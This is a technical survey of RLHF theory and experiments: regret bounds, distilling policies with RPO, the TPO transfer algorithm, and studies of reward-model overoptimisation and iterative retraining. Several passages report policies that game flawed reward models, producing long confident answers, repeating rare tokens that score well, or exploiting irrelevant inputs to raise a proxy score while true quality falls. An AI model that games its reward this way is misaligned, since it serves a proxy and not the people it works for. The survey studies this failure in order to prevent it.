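Huang and colleagues prove an error bound of the same form for estimated values. They fit a reward model to the comparisons and average its scores over each policy's responses. With N comparisons involving a given policy, the error is of order e^(2R)/√N, so separating two policies takes on the order of e^(4R)/Δ² comparisons. The constants in the proof are much larger than in the simple calculation. For R = 1 and Δ = 0.1, separating the policies takes about 1.4 million comparisons times a logarithmic factor under this bound.

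Choosing by win rate alone can also return the wrong policy. A policy that always answers A beats the best policy in 55.1% of comparisons, but its regularised value is 0.204 lower. The developer must subtract the KL penalty, which requires no labels to compute because it depends only on the models' probabilities.

Choosing among more candidates takes more comparisons. Testing 20 past policies against a common opponent, at a resolution of 0.1, takes about 3,200 comparisons per policy, or 64,000 in total. With fewer comparisons, the choice depends more on chance. If 20 equally good policies each get 400 comparisons, the highest estimate is on average about 0.19 too high, so a developer who wants to know how good the chosen policy is needs fresh comparisons.

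Validation is poorly suited to fine distinctions because detecting a gap of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons. After T comparisons, a learner with √T regret has an average gap of order 1/√T, and detecting a difference of that size takes about T more comparisons per candidate. If the gap is of order 1/T, detecting it takes about T². So validation is mainly useful for catching large failures, such as a policy that has become much worse late in the run.

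Validation can catch them only if its labels are independent of the flaw. If the developer validates with the swapped reward model, the swapped policy will be selected. Validation also doesn't help if every past policy is poor, as in Xie and colleagues' bad case for online DPO.

### Keeping the last policy

A regret bound doesn't justify returning the last policy, though this is the natural choice in practice because that policy was trained on the most data and returning it takes no further labels or computation. If regret is 1,000 over a million rounds, the average gap is 0.001, but the last policy could still have a gap of 0.5.

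An optimistic learner can produce such a policy because it sometimes tries uncertain responses late in the run. XPO's proof limits the error on a policy's own new responses only when that error is summed over all rounds.

Greedy sampling is an exception. To prove their logarithmic regret bound, Wang and colleagues bound the error in each round separately, so their proof also covers the last policy. Multiplying their bound on the squared error by η shows that the gap in round t is at most of order ηe^(2η)/t, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee for the last policy is better than the one for the average policy by a factor of about log T, because the average includes the early rounds, where the bound is larger.

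This guarantee depends on a strong penalty and on realizability. Without realizability, the last policy may be no safer than earlier ones. The proof also assumes an exact fit in every round, so it doesn't cover a last training step that goes wrong.

### Distilling a policy from all the data

A developer can instead use the online run to collect data, then compute a new policy from all the comparisons at the end. Huang and colleagues do this with a pessimistic offline method. Pessimism suits the end of a run because no later labels can correct an overestimate.

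The method is regularised preference optimisation (RPO), which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, developed for fixed datasets. RPO chooses the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward function:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{L(r)+\lambda\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\rm ref})\Big)\Big\}.$$

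Here L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under r, and λ sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline policy π_base is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

Suppose the data contain many comparisons of A with B but none with C, and the baseline policy never chooses C. Lowering C's reward then doesn't worsen the fit, so the minimum over r gives C the lowest reward allowed. The resulting policy chooses C as rarely as the penalty permits, even if a maximum-likelihood fit would rate C highly. A keeps its advantage over B because the labels favor A, so lowering its reward relative to B's would increase L(r).

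The max-min problem is hard to solve for a language model, but it simplifies if the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. The best policy for a fixed reward is then its Gibbs policy, and the same substitution as in VPO leaves, apart from a constant,

$$\min_\pi\ \big[\text{DPO loss}\big]\;-\;\lambda\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Minimizing it raises the probability of familiar responses, so RPO avoids unfamiliar ones. XPO uses almost the same term with the opposite sign, which lowers that probability to encourage exploration.

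Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses that have the same rewards as A, B and C, and a single comparison in which A beats B. Any policy that sometimes gives A and never gives B minimises the DPO loss, even one that gives C half the time. RPO also trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, so it always gives A.

Exchanging the maximum and the minimum is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, as the class of linear functions is, and meets a technical condition. Neural networks generally don't form a convex class, so the simple objective is only an approximation for them.

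Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with RPO, using the preferred responses as the baseline. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. Each comparison used 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 23.3% for RPO and 21.2% for DPO with the first model, and 15.5% and 15.4% with the second. During training, RPO kept the probability of the preferred responses notably higher than DPO did. The experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't test distillation after an online run.

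### The distilled policy's guarantee

The original theorem covers independent comparisons from a fixed distribution and measures reward without a penalty. Huang and colleagues extend it to regularised value and to online data, where each policy depends on earlier labels. One response in every pair must come from the reference policy, which also serves as RPO's baseline. The best policy must lie in the policy class Π, and people must choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

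Let π̄ be the averaged policy of the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distilled policy falls short of any policy π that is a mixture of policies in Π by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,\big(\mathrm{Cov}(\pi\mid\bar\pi)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The averaged policy covers itself perfectly, so the distilled policy can't be much worse than the averaged one. With R = 1, five candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a million comparisons, the distilled policy falls short by at most 0.036. This bound holds at any β, and the developer needs to keep only one model.

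For a comparison with the best policy, the coverage lemma takes over. The averaged policy's gap is at most Reg(T)/T, so a learner with low regret also covers the best policy well. Substituting this into the bound gives Huang and colleagues' theorem:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\tilde O\left(e^{2R}\left[1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\beta T}\right]\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

If regret grows like √T, the second term in the square brackets shrinks to zero. The gap is then of order e^(2R)/√T, with no factor of the eluder dimension or coverability coefficient. The averaged policy's bound also falls like 1/√T, but it keeps these factors however large T is.

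When the penalty is weak, the improvement appears only after a long run. Suppose R = 1 and regret is 10√T. Ignoring logarithms, the second term drops below 1 after about 1.3 million comparisons at β = 0.5, and after about 2 × 10²¹ comparisons at β = 0.1.

The remaining "logarithmic" factor can also be large. The notation omits a factor of √(log |Π|), and log |Π| is of order d for a class with d parameters, so the distilled policy's bound still grows as √d. For a linear reward model with 4,096 features, that bound is of order 64/√T, compared with 4,096/√T for the averaged policy if regret is of order d√T.

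RPO needs no new labels, although the exact version has to solve a max-min problem over all mixtures of policies in the class. It can't recover a response that the run never tried. In the earlier example where the reference policy gives the good response once in 10,000 tries, a learner without optimism would probably have nothing useful to distil after 1,000 comparisons. Pessimism allows only for sampling noise, so it doesn't protect against biased labels.

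### Comparing the distilled and last policies

The distilled policy's 1/√T rate is slower than the 1/T rate that greedy sampling implies for its last policy. The constants reverse the order for shorter runs. With η = 2, five candidates and δ = 0.05, the bounds on the value gap are:

| Rounds | Last policy of greedy sampling | Distilled policy, if coverage is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37 | 0.036 |
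| 100 million | 0.0048 | 0.0036 |
| 10 billion | 0.00006 | 0.00036 |

The first column of bounds assumes numerical rewards and the second assumes comparisons. Assuming perfect coverage is also optimistic, particularly for a run of a million rounds. The lemma guarantees good coverage only if the run's regret is low enough, and the regret bound proved for greedy sampling is too large at a million rounds.

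The slower rate may come from the analysis of RPO, which doesn't use the fact that small reward errors have only a squared effect under the penalty. Wu and colleagues use the penalty's structure to prove that a plain fit to a fixed dataset, without pessimism, needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons to come within ε of the best policy, while RPO's analysis requires on the order of 1/ε². The last policy of a greedy run is itself a plain fit to nearly all the data, so under a strong penalty there is little theoretical reason to distil.

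Distillation is more useful after an optimistic run, where the last policy has no guarantee of its own. The distilled policy is at least nearly as good as the run's average. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues also use distilled policies during the run to collect new comparisons.

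## Using existing flawed reward models early and dropping them later

Developers often have reward models from other tasks when they start collecting comparisons, but don't know how well these models fit the new task. Huang and colleagues use these models to choose which responses people compare, while people still supply all the labels. Early in the run, the learner tries to find the best of these models and relies on it. Later it switches to a distilled policy, which keeps improving as comparisons accumulate.

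### What a flawed source can contribute

The learner has W source reward models, all with scores between 0 and R. Each has a Gibbs policy, called the source policy, and Δ(w) is the value gap of source w's policy. The learner doesn't know these gaps in advance, and the smallest is Δmin. An existing language model can also serve as a source, because any policy π is the Gibbs policy of the reward β log(π/π₀) when π₀ is the reference policy.

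Suppose a source scores A and B at 0.75 each and C at 0, so it doesn't distinguish the best response from the second best. At β = 0.5, its policy gives A and B 45% of the time each and has a value gap of 0.054. Its responses are still very informative about the best policy, with a coverage coefficient of only 1.20. The source's mistake affects which responses appear in the data but not how people label them. People often compare A with B, and their labels show that A is better.

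The target here is always the true reward, whereas training on AI feedback replaces human labels with a model's judgements and makes the model's preferences the target.

A source policy should lose little reward and produce informative comparisons. Under the KL penalty, a policy whose value is close enough to the best policy's is guaranteed to cover the best policy well, so Huang and colleagues select sources by estimated value alone.

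### How TPO chooses a policy

The algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), divides the T rounds into blocks of N. In the first αN rounds of each block, an ordinary online algorithm such as XPO chooses the policy, using only the comparisons from its own rounds. In the remaining rounds, called transfer rounds, the learner chooses between the source policies and the distilled policy. In every round, one response comes from the chosen policy and the other from the reference policy.

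In each transfer round:

1. The learner fits a reward function r̂ to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It computes an optimistic estimate of each source policy's value.
3. It distils a new policy from all the comparisons with RPO and computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's value.
4. It uses the policy with the highest estimate.

After the last round, the learner returns a policy distilled from all the data.

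All the estimates are relative to the reference policy's value, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. For source w, with policy π_w, the optimistic estimate is

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_w}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w,\pi_{\rm ref})+16e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|WT/\delta)}{N_w}},$$

where N_w is the number of rounds in which the learner has used that source, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the failure probability. The last term is infinite for a source that the learner has never used, so it tries every source at least once.

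For the distilled policy π̂, the estimate is

$$\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi_{\rm ref})+\tfrac1\lambda\big[L(r)-L(\hat r)\big]\Big\}-2c\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of comparisons, c is a constant, L is the loss in RPO, and λ is the strength of its pessimism. The true reward is one of the functions in the minimum, so the minimum is at most π̂'s true value relative to the reference policy, plus a term for how much worse the true reward fits the data than r̂ does. With high probability, that term is no larger than the final deduction.

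### Why the two estimates err in opposite directions

Because a source policy never changes, if the learner overestimates its value and uses it, the new comparisons are about that same policy, so they shrink the bonus and correct the estimate. If the learner underestimated a good source, it might never use that source again. Optimism avoids this mistake, and trying a poor source adds only limited regret.

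The distilled policy changes whenever new data arrive, so the learner can't count how often it has used that policy. The learner also doesn't need to use the distilled policy to improve it, because comparisons collected with any policy go into the next distillation. The learner can therefore wait to use the distilled policy until it is clearly good.

The pessimistic estimate also guarantees that the distilled policy, whenever the learner chooses it, is at least as good as the best source, so its value gap is at most Δmin. This holds because the learner chooses the distilled policy only when a lower bound on its value exceeds an upper bound on the value of every source.

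The optimistic bonuses are larger than necessary because they count only the rounds in which the learner used the source itself. The error bound in the proof allows a smaller bonus that replaces 1/N_w with Cov(π_w | π̄)/n, where π̄ is the average of all the policies used so far. In the example, the source that swaps A and B often gives the same responses as the source that scores them equally. After 1,000 rounds with the equal-scoring source, the learner knows the swapped source's value as accurately as after 835 rounds with the swapped source itself, so it could reject the swapped source without ever using it.

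TPO's candidates also don't include the reference policy, even though that policy is better than the swapped source in the example. A developer can fix this by adding a source that scores all responses equally, since the Gibbs policy for equal scores is the reference policy.

### The regret theorem

TPO works with any online algorithm whose regret is of order Re^(2R)·√(Ct), where C measures the complexity of the policy class. For XPO, C is the coverability coefficient. The best policy must be in the class, and labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model. With high probability, regret after t rounds is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

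$$\underbrace{Re^{2R}\sqrt{\alpha C t}}_{\text{online rounds}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\tau}\min\{\Delta_{\min},\,\iota_\tau\}}_{\text{best available candidate}}+\underbrace{\min\Big\{e^{2R}\sqrt{(1-\alpha)Wt},\ \sum_{w}\frac{e^{4R}}{\Delta(w)}\Big\}}_{\text{finding the best source}}.$$

The middle sum runs over the transfer rounds τ, and the last over the sources with a positive gap. The number ι_τ limits the distilled policy's value gap in round τ:

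$$\iota_\tau=\frac{Re^{2R}}{\sqrt\tau}\,\min\Big\{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\bar\pi_\tau),\ \frac{\sqrt C}{\alpha}\Big\},$$

where π̄_τ is the average of the policies up to that round.

The bonus determines how much regret the learner incurs while finding the best source. The learner keeps using a clearly inferior source only while the bonus is comparable to that source's gap Δ(w), which lasts on the order of e^(4R)/Δ(w)² rounds. Each of these rounds adds Δ(w) to the regret, so the total is of order e^(4R)/Δ(w). If one source is perfect, Δmin is zero and the regret from transfer rounds stops growing, apart from logarithmic terms.

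The alternative limit √C/α explains why TPO still needs online rounds. After the first block, these rounds supply at least a fraction of about α/2 of the data, so the data cover the average online policy with a coefficient of at most 2/α. The distilled policy therefore can't be much worse than that policy, even if all the sources are useless.

### The two stages, with numbers

Huang and colleagues treat R and β as constants and interpret the theorem in two stages. During about the first W²/Δmin² rounds, regret in the transfer rounds is of order W√T. After that, and once T is large enough, it is of order √T.

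With four sources and Δmin = 0.05, the stages meet at 6,400 rounds, where the first-stage bound is 4 × 80 = 320. A learner that uses the best source in every round loses 0.05 each time, so its regret after 6,400 rounds is also 320. The two figures match because the first-stage bound comes from replacing Δmin·T with W√T, which is larger before the stages meet and equal when they do.

If all constants and coverage coefficients are 1, the distilled policy takes over after 400 rounds, when ι_τ = 1/√τ falls below 0.05, rather than at the threshold of 6,400. On a conference poster, Huang and colleagues give this earlier point, 1/Δmin², as the boundary between the stages. The regret from finding the best source stops growing after 1,600 rounds, at 80 or less, and by 6,400 rounds it is no larger than √T.

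Adding up these terms, and leaving out the online rounds, gives a more detailed comparison:

| Rounds | Best source in every round | TPO's bound for transfer rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 60 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 140 |
| 6,400 | 320 | 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,060 |

TPO's bound is higher at first because the learner has to find out which source is best, whereas the other learner is given this information. After 3,600 rounds TPO's bound is lower, and the difference keeps growing because a fixed source adds the same amount of regret in every round, however small its flaw.

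### How a weak penalty delays the switch

These figures leave out two factors that can be very large, e^(2R) and the coverage coefficient. While the learner depends on the best source, its average value gap is about Δmin. The coverage lemma then gives an upper bound on the coefficient of about 6.8 at β = 0.5 and R = 1, but 240 million at β = 0.1.

With both factors put back into ι_τ, the distilled policy at β = 0.5 is guaranteed to be better than the best source only after about 1 million rounds, rather than 400. At β = 0.1, √C/α is the better limit, but with the paper's choice of α this guarantee still takes at least 10 trillion rounds. Until then, the proved regret grows by Δmin per round, the same rate as if the learner always used its best source.

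The switch could come much sooner because the coverage lemma is often loose. For the source that scores A and B equally, the true coefficient at β = 0.5 is 1.20, which would bring the switch forward to about 31,000 rounds. At β = 0.1, the true coefficient is only about 2, while the lemma's bound is 880 million. But a learner doesn't know the true coefficient, and the theorem has to cover the worst case.

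The constants in the proof delay this further. With R = 1, four sources, five candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, a source's bonus is 526/√N_w. It stays above 1, the whole reward range, until the learner has used that source about 277,000 times. With these constants, the √(WT) term for finding the best source is larger than T until T reaches about 87 million.

### Does the complexity of the policy class really disappear?

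According to the abstract, the later √T bound does not depend on structural complexity measures. This holds for the coverability coefficient and the eluder dimension under two conditions.

As in the distilled policy's own guarantee, the notation still hides a factor of order √d for a class with d parameters.

T must also be large enough for the average policy's coverage coefficient to approach 1. For distillation after an online run with regret C′√T, where C′ is another complexity measure, Huang and colleagues put this point at the order of

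$$T\ \gtrsim\ \frac{C'^{\,2}}{\beta^{2}}\,\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)^2,$$

where κ is the function from the coverage lemma. The squared factor is about e^(4R/β) for a weak penalty, or 2 × 10¹⁷ at R/β = 10. A more complex class also has to wait longer, so complexity moves from the bound itself to the point at which the bound applies.

Some of the exponential waiting time may be unavoidable for algorithms like XPO. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that existing optimistic algorithms can have linear regret over exponentially long runs.

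### Choosing the share of online rounds

The online rounds contribute regret of order √(αCt), so the total bound still contains C unless α is small. Huang and colleagues set α = e^(−R/β). No policy in the class gives a response more than e^(R/β) times as often as the reference policy, so C is at most e^(R/β) and αC is at most 1.

At R/β = 2, this means about one online round in seven. At R/β = 10, it means one in 22,000, so a block must have at least 22,000 rounds to include one online round. The theorem applies only from the end of the first block, so it does not cover the first 6,400 rounds, where the sources were supposed to help most.

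A small α also weakens the protection against bad sources. The limit √C/α is then at least 22,000, so the distilled policy is guaranteed to compete with the average online policy only after a very long run.

If developers have good reason to believe that one source is close to the true reward, the paper advises them to prefer a larger α. This appears to be the wrong way round, because a larger α means more online rounds and fewer transfer rounds. Suppose C = 100 and the run lasts 6,400 rounds. Ignoring other constants, the distilled policy and the cost of finding the best source, the bound is √(αCt) + (1 − α)Δmin·t:

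| Δmin | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 311 | 598 |
| 0.2 | 1,405 | 1,206 |

With a good source, the smaller α has about half the regret. The larger α is better only when all the sources are poor.

Huang and colleagues suggest gradually reducing α to zero, which they say can also give √T regret. This is probably more sensible than keeping α fixed at a tiny value, because the learner collects online data early, when it has the least information about the sources, and phases out online rounds later.

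### What √T adds to logarithmic regret

TPO can run without any sources, using only online learning and distillation. Huang and colleagues say that its √T bound then strictly improves on earlier results for ordinary online RLHF. Those results are the √T bounds for XPO, SELM, VPO and the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, which all depend on the complexity of the class.

But Wu and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for greedy sampling on the same objective, and Wang and colleagues improved it. Like TPO's bound, it needs realizability and a penalty that is not too weak. For a long enough run, greedy sampling therefore has a better bound than TPO, and it is a much simpler algorithm that uses no sources.

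TPO could still help early on. At β = 0.5, the greedy bound for numerical rewards exceeds T until about 7 million rounds, and a good source reward model could prevent many poor responses before then. TPO's constants are too large to prove this benefit, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on them.

A combination might get both benefits if the learner replaced XPO with greedy sampling in the online rounds and replaced RPO's distilled policy with the Gibbs policy of an ordinary reward fit. The second change is needed because the guarantee for the distilled policy improves only like 1/√τ, while the Gibbs policy's gap falls like 1/τ under a strong penalty. The regret from finding the best source is already constant up to logarithms when the gaps are fixed. Total regret could then probably be logarithmic, although Huang and colleagues don't analyse this version.

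### Choosing sources by win rate

TPO has to solve RPO's max-min problem in every transfer round, which is impractical for a language model. In the practical version, the learner keeps only one policy of its own, the learning policy, and updates it with DPO, XPO or a similar method. There is no separate distilled policy.

For each prompt, the learner picks from the source policies and the learning policy the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its win rate against the learning policy. A person then compares a response from the chosen policy with one from the learning policy. The learner uses the label to train the learning policy and update the estimated win rate. Huang and colleagues' later poster describes the rule as learning from an expert until the learner beats it.

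The learning policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so a source should be useful while its win rate against it is above 50%. Huang and colleagues set the threshold at 55% to require a clear advantage. The bonus added to a source's estimated win rate is 1/√m after m uses. If the estimates are accurate, the learner drops a source with a win rate of 45% after 100 uses and one with 50% after 400. A source at 54% would last for 10,000 uses, the number of prompts in one iteration of their experiment. As the learning policy improves, the sources' win rates fall, and the learner returns to ordinary online learning.

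Sampling from a source policy would normally require training a separate model for each source. The practical version avoids this by drawing 32 responses from the learning policy and keeping the four that the source scores highest. It adds four other responses from the learning policy, and the simulated labeller scores all eight. The source wins if the labeller's highest-scoring response is one of its four. DPO then trains on the best and worst of the eight.

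This approximation, which uses the source to rank the learning policy's responses, also worked better than training on the source's own responses, even when the source was a larger language model. Huang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's responses were too unlikely under the learning policy. But a source that only ranks the policy's responses can't introduce a good response that the policy almost never gives.

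### What a win rate says about coverage

To justify using win rates, Huang and colleagues prove that a policy that rarely beats the best policy also covers it poorly. If p is the chance that π beats π\*, their lemma gives, for every γ > 0,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{(\gamma+2p)\log(1+1/\gamma)}}.$$

The best policy is unknown, so the full lemma allows any comparison policy. It adds √(gap/(2β)) to the denominator, where gap is the comparison policy's value gap. The learning policy becomes a better comparison as it approaches the best policy.

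The published proof drops a factor of 2, but when π\* is the comparison policy, a shorter argument gives a stronger result. For a single prompt, let S be the sum of √(π\*(y)π(y)) over all responses y. The paper's argument shows that S² is at most (γ + 2p)·log(1 + 1/γ), and by a standard inequality between Rényi divergences, the coverage coefficient is at least 1/S². The square root in the lemma is therefore unnecessary. For a policy that wins 1% of the time, the lemma gives a coefficient of at least 2.7, and the stronger version gives at least 7.5.

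Neither version is informative if p is 25% or more, because the bound is then at most 1 for every γ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the worst response beats the best one 27% of the time. The lemma can therefore rule out a source only if rewards differ by more than log 3, or about 1.1.

The policy that always answers A shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee good coverage either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A companion inequality in their appendix implies that the learner should also avoid sources that almost always beat a near-optimal policy, since these may win by departing too far from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues still prefer such sources because the sources probably cover high-reward responses well and may be useful in practice.

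The practical rule is therefore a reasonable heuristic that the regret theorem doesn't cover. The rule also uses one win rate per source, averaged over all prompts, so it can't account for one source being better for medical questions and another for poetry. Huang and colleagues leave choosing sources by prompt type to future work.

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) chooses a reward model separately for each preference pair. Its method, BayesianRouter, first learns the strengths of several reward models from existing preference data. During iterative DPO, it keeps updating this knowledge and makes each choice by Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible quality for each model and picks the model with the highest draw. In the paper's experiments, BayesianRouter did better than any single reward model and better than ensembles. However, the chosen reward model judges the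 pair, whereas in TPO people judge every pair and the sources only help to choose the responses.

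## Whether early gains last in experiments

Even a badly flawed reward model can improve a policy at first. In the three-response example, the reward model that swaps A and B still ranks both of them above C. A little training on its scores moves probability away from the worst response, so the average true reward rises. More training then moves probability from A to B, and the true reward falls again. The Gibbs policies of the swapped scores go through both phases as the penalty weakens:

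| β | KL divergence from the reference policy | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.660 | 0.560 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.788 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.997 | 0.503 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, while the true reward peaks near β = 0.5 and then returns almost to its starting value. The last column omits the KL penalty because most experiments plot the true reward against the KL divergence instead of combining the two into the regularised value J.

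Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern, overoptimisation, with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They used its labels to train other reward models and then optimised against those, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gain in true reward:

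$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\text{reinforcement learning}:\ d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. With best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

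In experiments with a fixed reward model, Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the reward model's score but didn't measurably improve the true reward. The penalty therefore had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although they warn that the result may depend on their training settings. This doesn't contradict the theorems in which the penalty makes exploration easier, because those theorems assume the learner can collect new labels.

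Developers see the same pattern in ordinary training runs, according to Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF. The training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The policy typically gives long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or repeats rare tokens because they happen to score well.

### Four iterations with a simulated labeller

Wolf and colleagues tested over four iterations whether fresh labels reduce overoptimisation. A simulated labeller with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels for reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating RLHF.

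In each iteration, Wolf and colleagues collected labels for 1,000 prompts, trained a reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen prompts with both the small reward model and the 7-billion-parameter one. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

In the first iteration, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. By the fourth iteration, the true score stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the data, as long as each policy started again from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the true scores also shrank with each iteration.

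Wolf and colleagues varied three choices, and report the results as curves of true score against KL divergence:

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | All labels so far | Best, most clearly at KL divergences of 50–200 |
| | Equal samples from each iteration | Slightly better than using only the newest labels |
| | Newest labels only | Much better than a single iteration, but below pooling |
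| Reward model used for training | Newest model | About as good as the two combinations below |
| | Average score of all models so far | No significant gain, and slower to run |
| | One model with averaged weights | No significant gain |
| Starting point of the policy | Original fine-tuned model | Most robust |
| | Part of the way towards the latest policy | Steady improvement on average, but badly overoptimised runs didn't recover |
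| | Latest policy | Average true score no higher than zero in the third and fourth iterations |

### Why pooling the labels helped

The regret proofs for greedy and optimistic learning rely on fitting the reward model to all past comparisons, which keeps its total error on them bounded. A learner that keeps only the newest labels loses this guarantee. It may stop overrating a type of response in one iteration and overrate it again in the next.

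But pooling also gives the reward model more data. After four iterations, the pooled dataset covers four times as many labelled prompts as the newest one. The equal samples help separate the two effects because they include labels from every iteration without the increase in size. Training on them worked only slightly better than training on the newest labels alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data.

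Gains levelled off after about three iterations. The theory predicts something similar even for a perfect model class, so the levelling off need not mean that the reward model is too simple. Suppose the value gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. After one, two, three and four equal batches, the gap is 100%, 50%, 33% and 25% of its value after the first batch, so the fourth batch removes only 8 percentage points. If the gap shrinks like 1/√n, the fourth batch also removes about 8 points. An improvement that small is hard to see in a noisy experiment.

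A reward model that is too simple would also produce a plateau, but at a lower level. Wolf and colleagues found that the 160-million-parameter reward models consistently did better than the 70-million ones, and that the gap to the true scores had not fully closed. Both findings could mean that the reward models were too small to imitate a labeller many times their size, or that they had too little data. Training one policy directly on the labeller's scores would show how much improvement was still possible.

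Average scores can also hide disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most in optimisation. To detect these, Wolf and colleagues standardised both sets of scores and compared their whole distributions. The distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every iteration, most quickly in the first. Retraining therefore reduced errors near the policy's current responses, but training the policy for long enough still exposed new ones.

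Combining reward models worked better at the larger model size. By the fourth iteration with 160 million parameters, averaging the scores of several reward models worked almost as well as pooling all the data, as did training on the lowest of their scores, a practical form of pessimism. With 70 million parameters, both methods were clearly worse than pooling.

### Why overoptimised policies didn't recover

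In the theory, each update starts again from the reference policy, so a bad policy has no direct effect on later ones. In experiments, starting each iteration from the original fine-tuned model approximates this restart.

When training continues from the previous policy, responses that have become rare are hard to recover, because PPO can strengthen only responses that the policy samples. In the earlier example, an unlucky learner gave A about once in 640 million responses. An exact Gibbs update would bring A back as soon as the estimate recovered, but PPO would have to wait until the policy sampled A. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to lost entropy, meaning that long training had left the policy with too little variety to improve.

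When each iteration starts from the original model, it has to repeat the progress of earlier ones within the same number of steps. Wolf and colleagues suspect that moving the starting point gradually could do as well or better after more iterations, especially with larger reward models, but they ran only four iterations, which was too few to test this.

These runs are far outside the range where the theorems based on the KL penalty give useful guarantees. The penalty used β = 0.0001, so even a KL divergence of 200 subtracted only 0.02 from the policy's reward. By comparison, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no Gibbs policy can have a KL divergence above 10. In practice, the number of PPO steps limited how far the policy moved.

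The weak penalty also makes it harder to prove that repeated retraining converges. Wolf and colleagues connect their setting to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later learn from. A theorem from that field guarantees convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. For exact Gibbs policies at β = 0.0001, however, changing the reward difference between two responses by 0.001 multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the reward model reaches a point where retraining on its own policy's responses would leave it unchanged, and that model could still be wrong about responses the policy never gives.

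### Alignment collapse

Retraining can fail even with thousands of updates. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) describe a cycle that leads to what they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time new labels correct those scores, the policy has moved to another region where the reward model is wrong.

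Their analysis starts from the fact that today's responses become tomorrow's training data. A policy optimiser that took this into account would maximise

$$\underbrace{r(y)}_{\text{current score}}+\underbrace{\langle g,\ I(y)\rangle}_{\text{effect on future scores}},$$

where I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters if response y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction in which changing those parameters raises the policy's average score. Standard training ignores the second term. Gauthier and colleagues derive the formula under the assumption that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex and so has a single best solution. In their own neural-network experiment, they checked 81 points during training, and the assumption failed at all of them.

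The exact term favours whatever raises future scores, which need not be what people want. The experiments use a simpler correction,

$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla r(y)\rVert^2,$$

where U is the true reward and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. It lowers the score of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Gauthier and colleagues call training with such a correction foresighted policy optimisation (FPO).

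The first test used a problem where a response is a list of 50 numbers. Only three of these affect the true reward, which has a single sharp peak. The reward model is linear, so it can't represent the peak. Over 300 updates, standard training increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise the reward model's score, and the true reward fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the ideal response.

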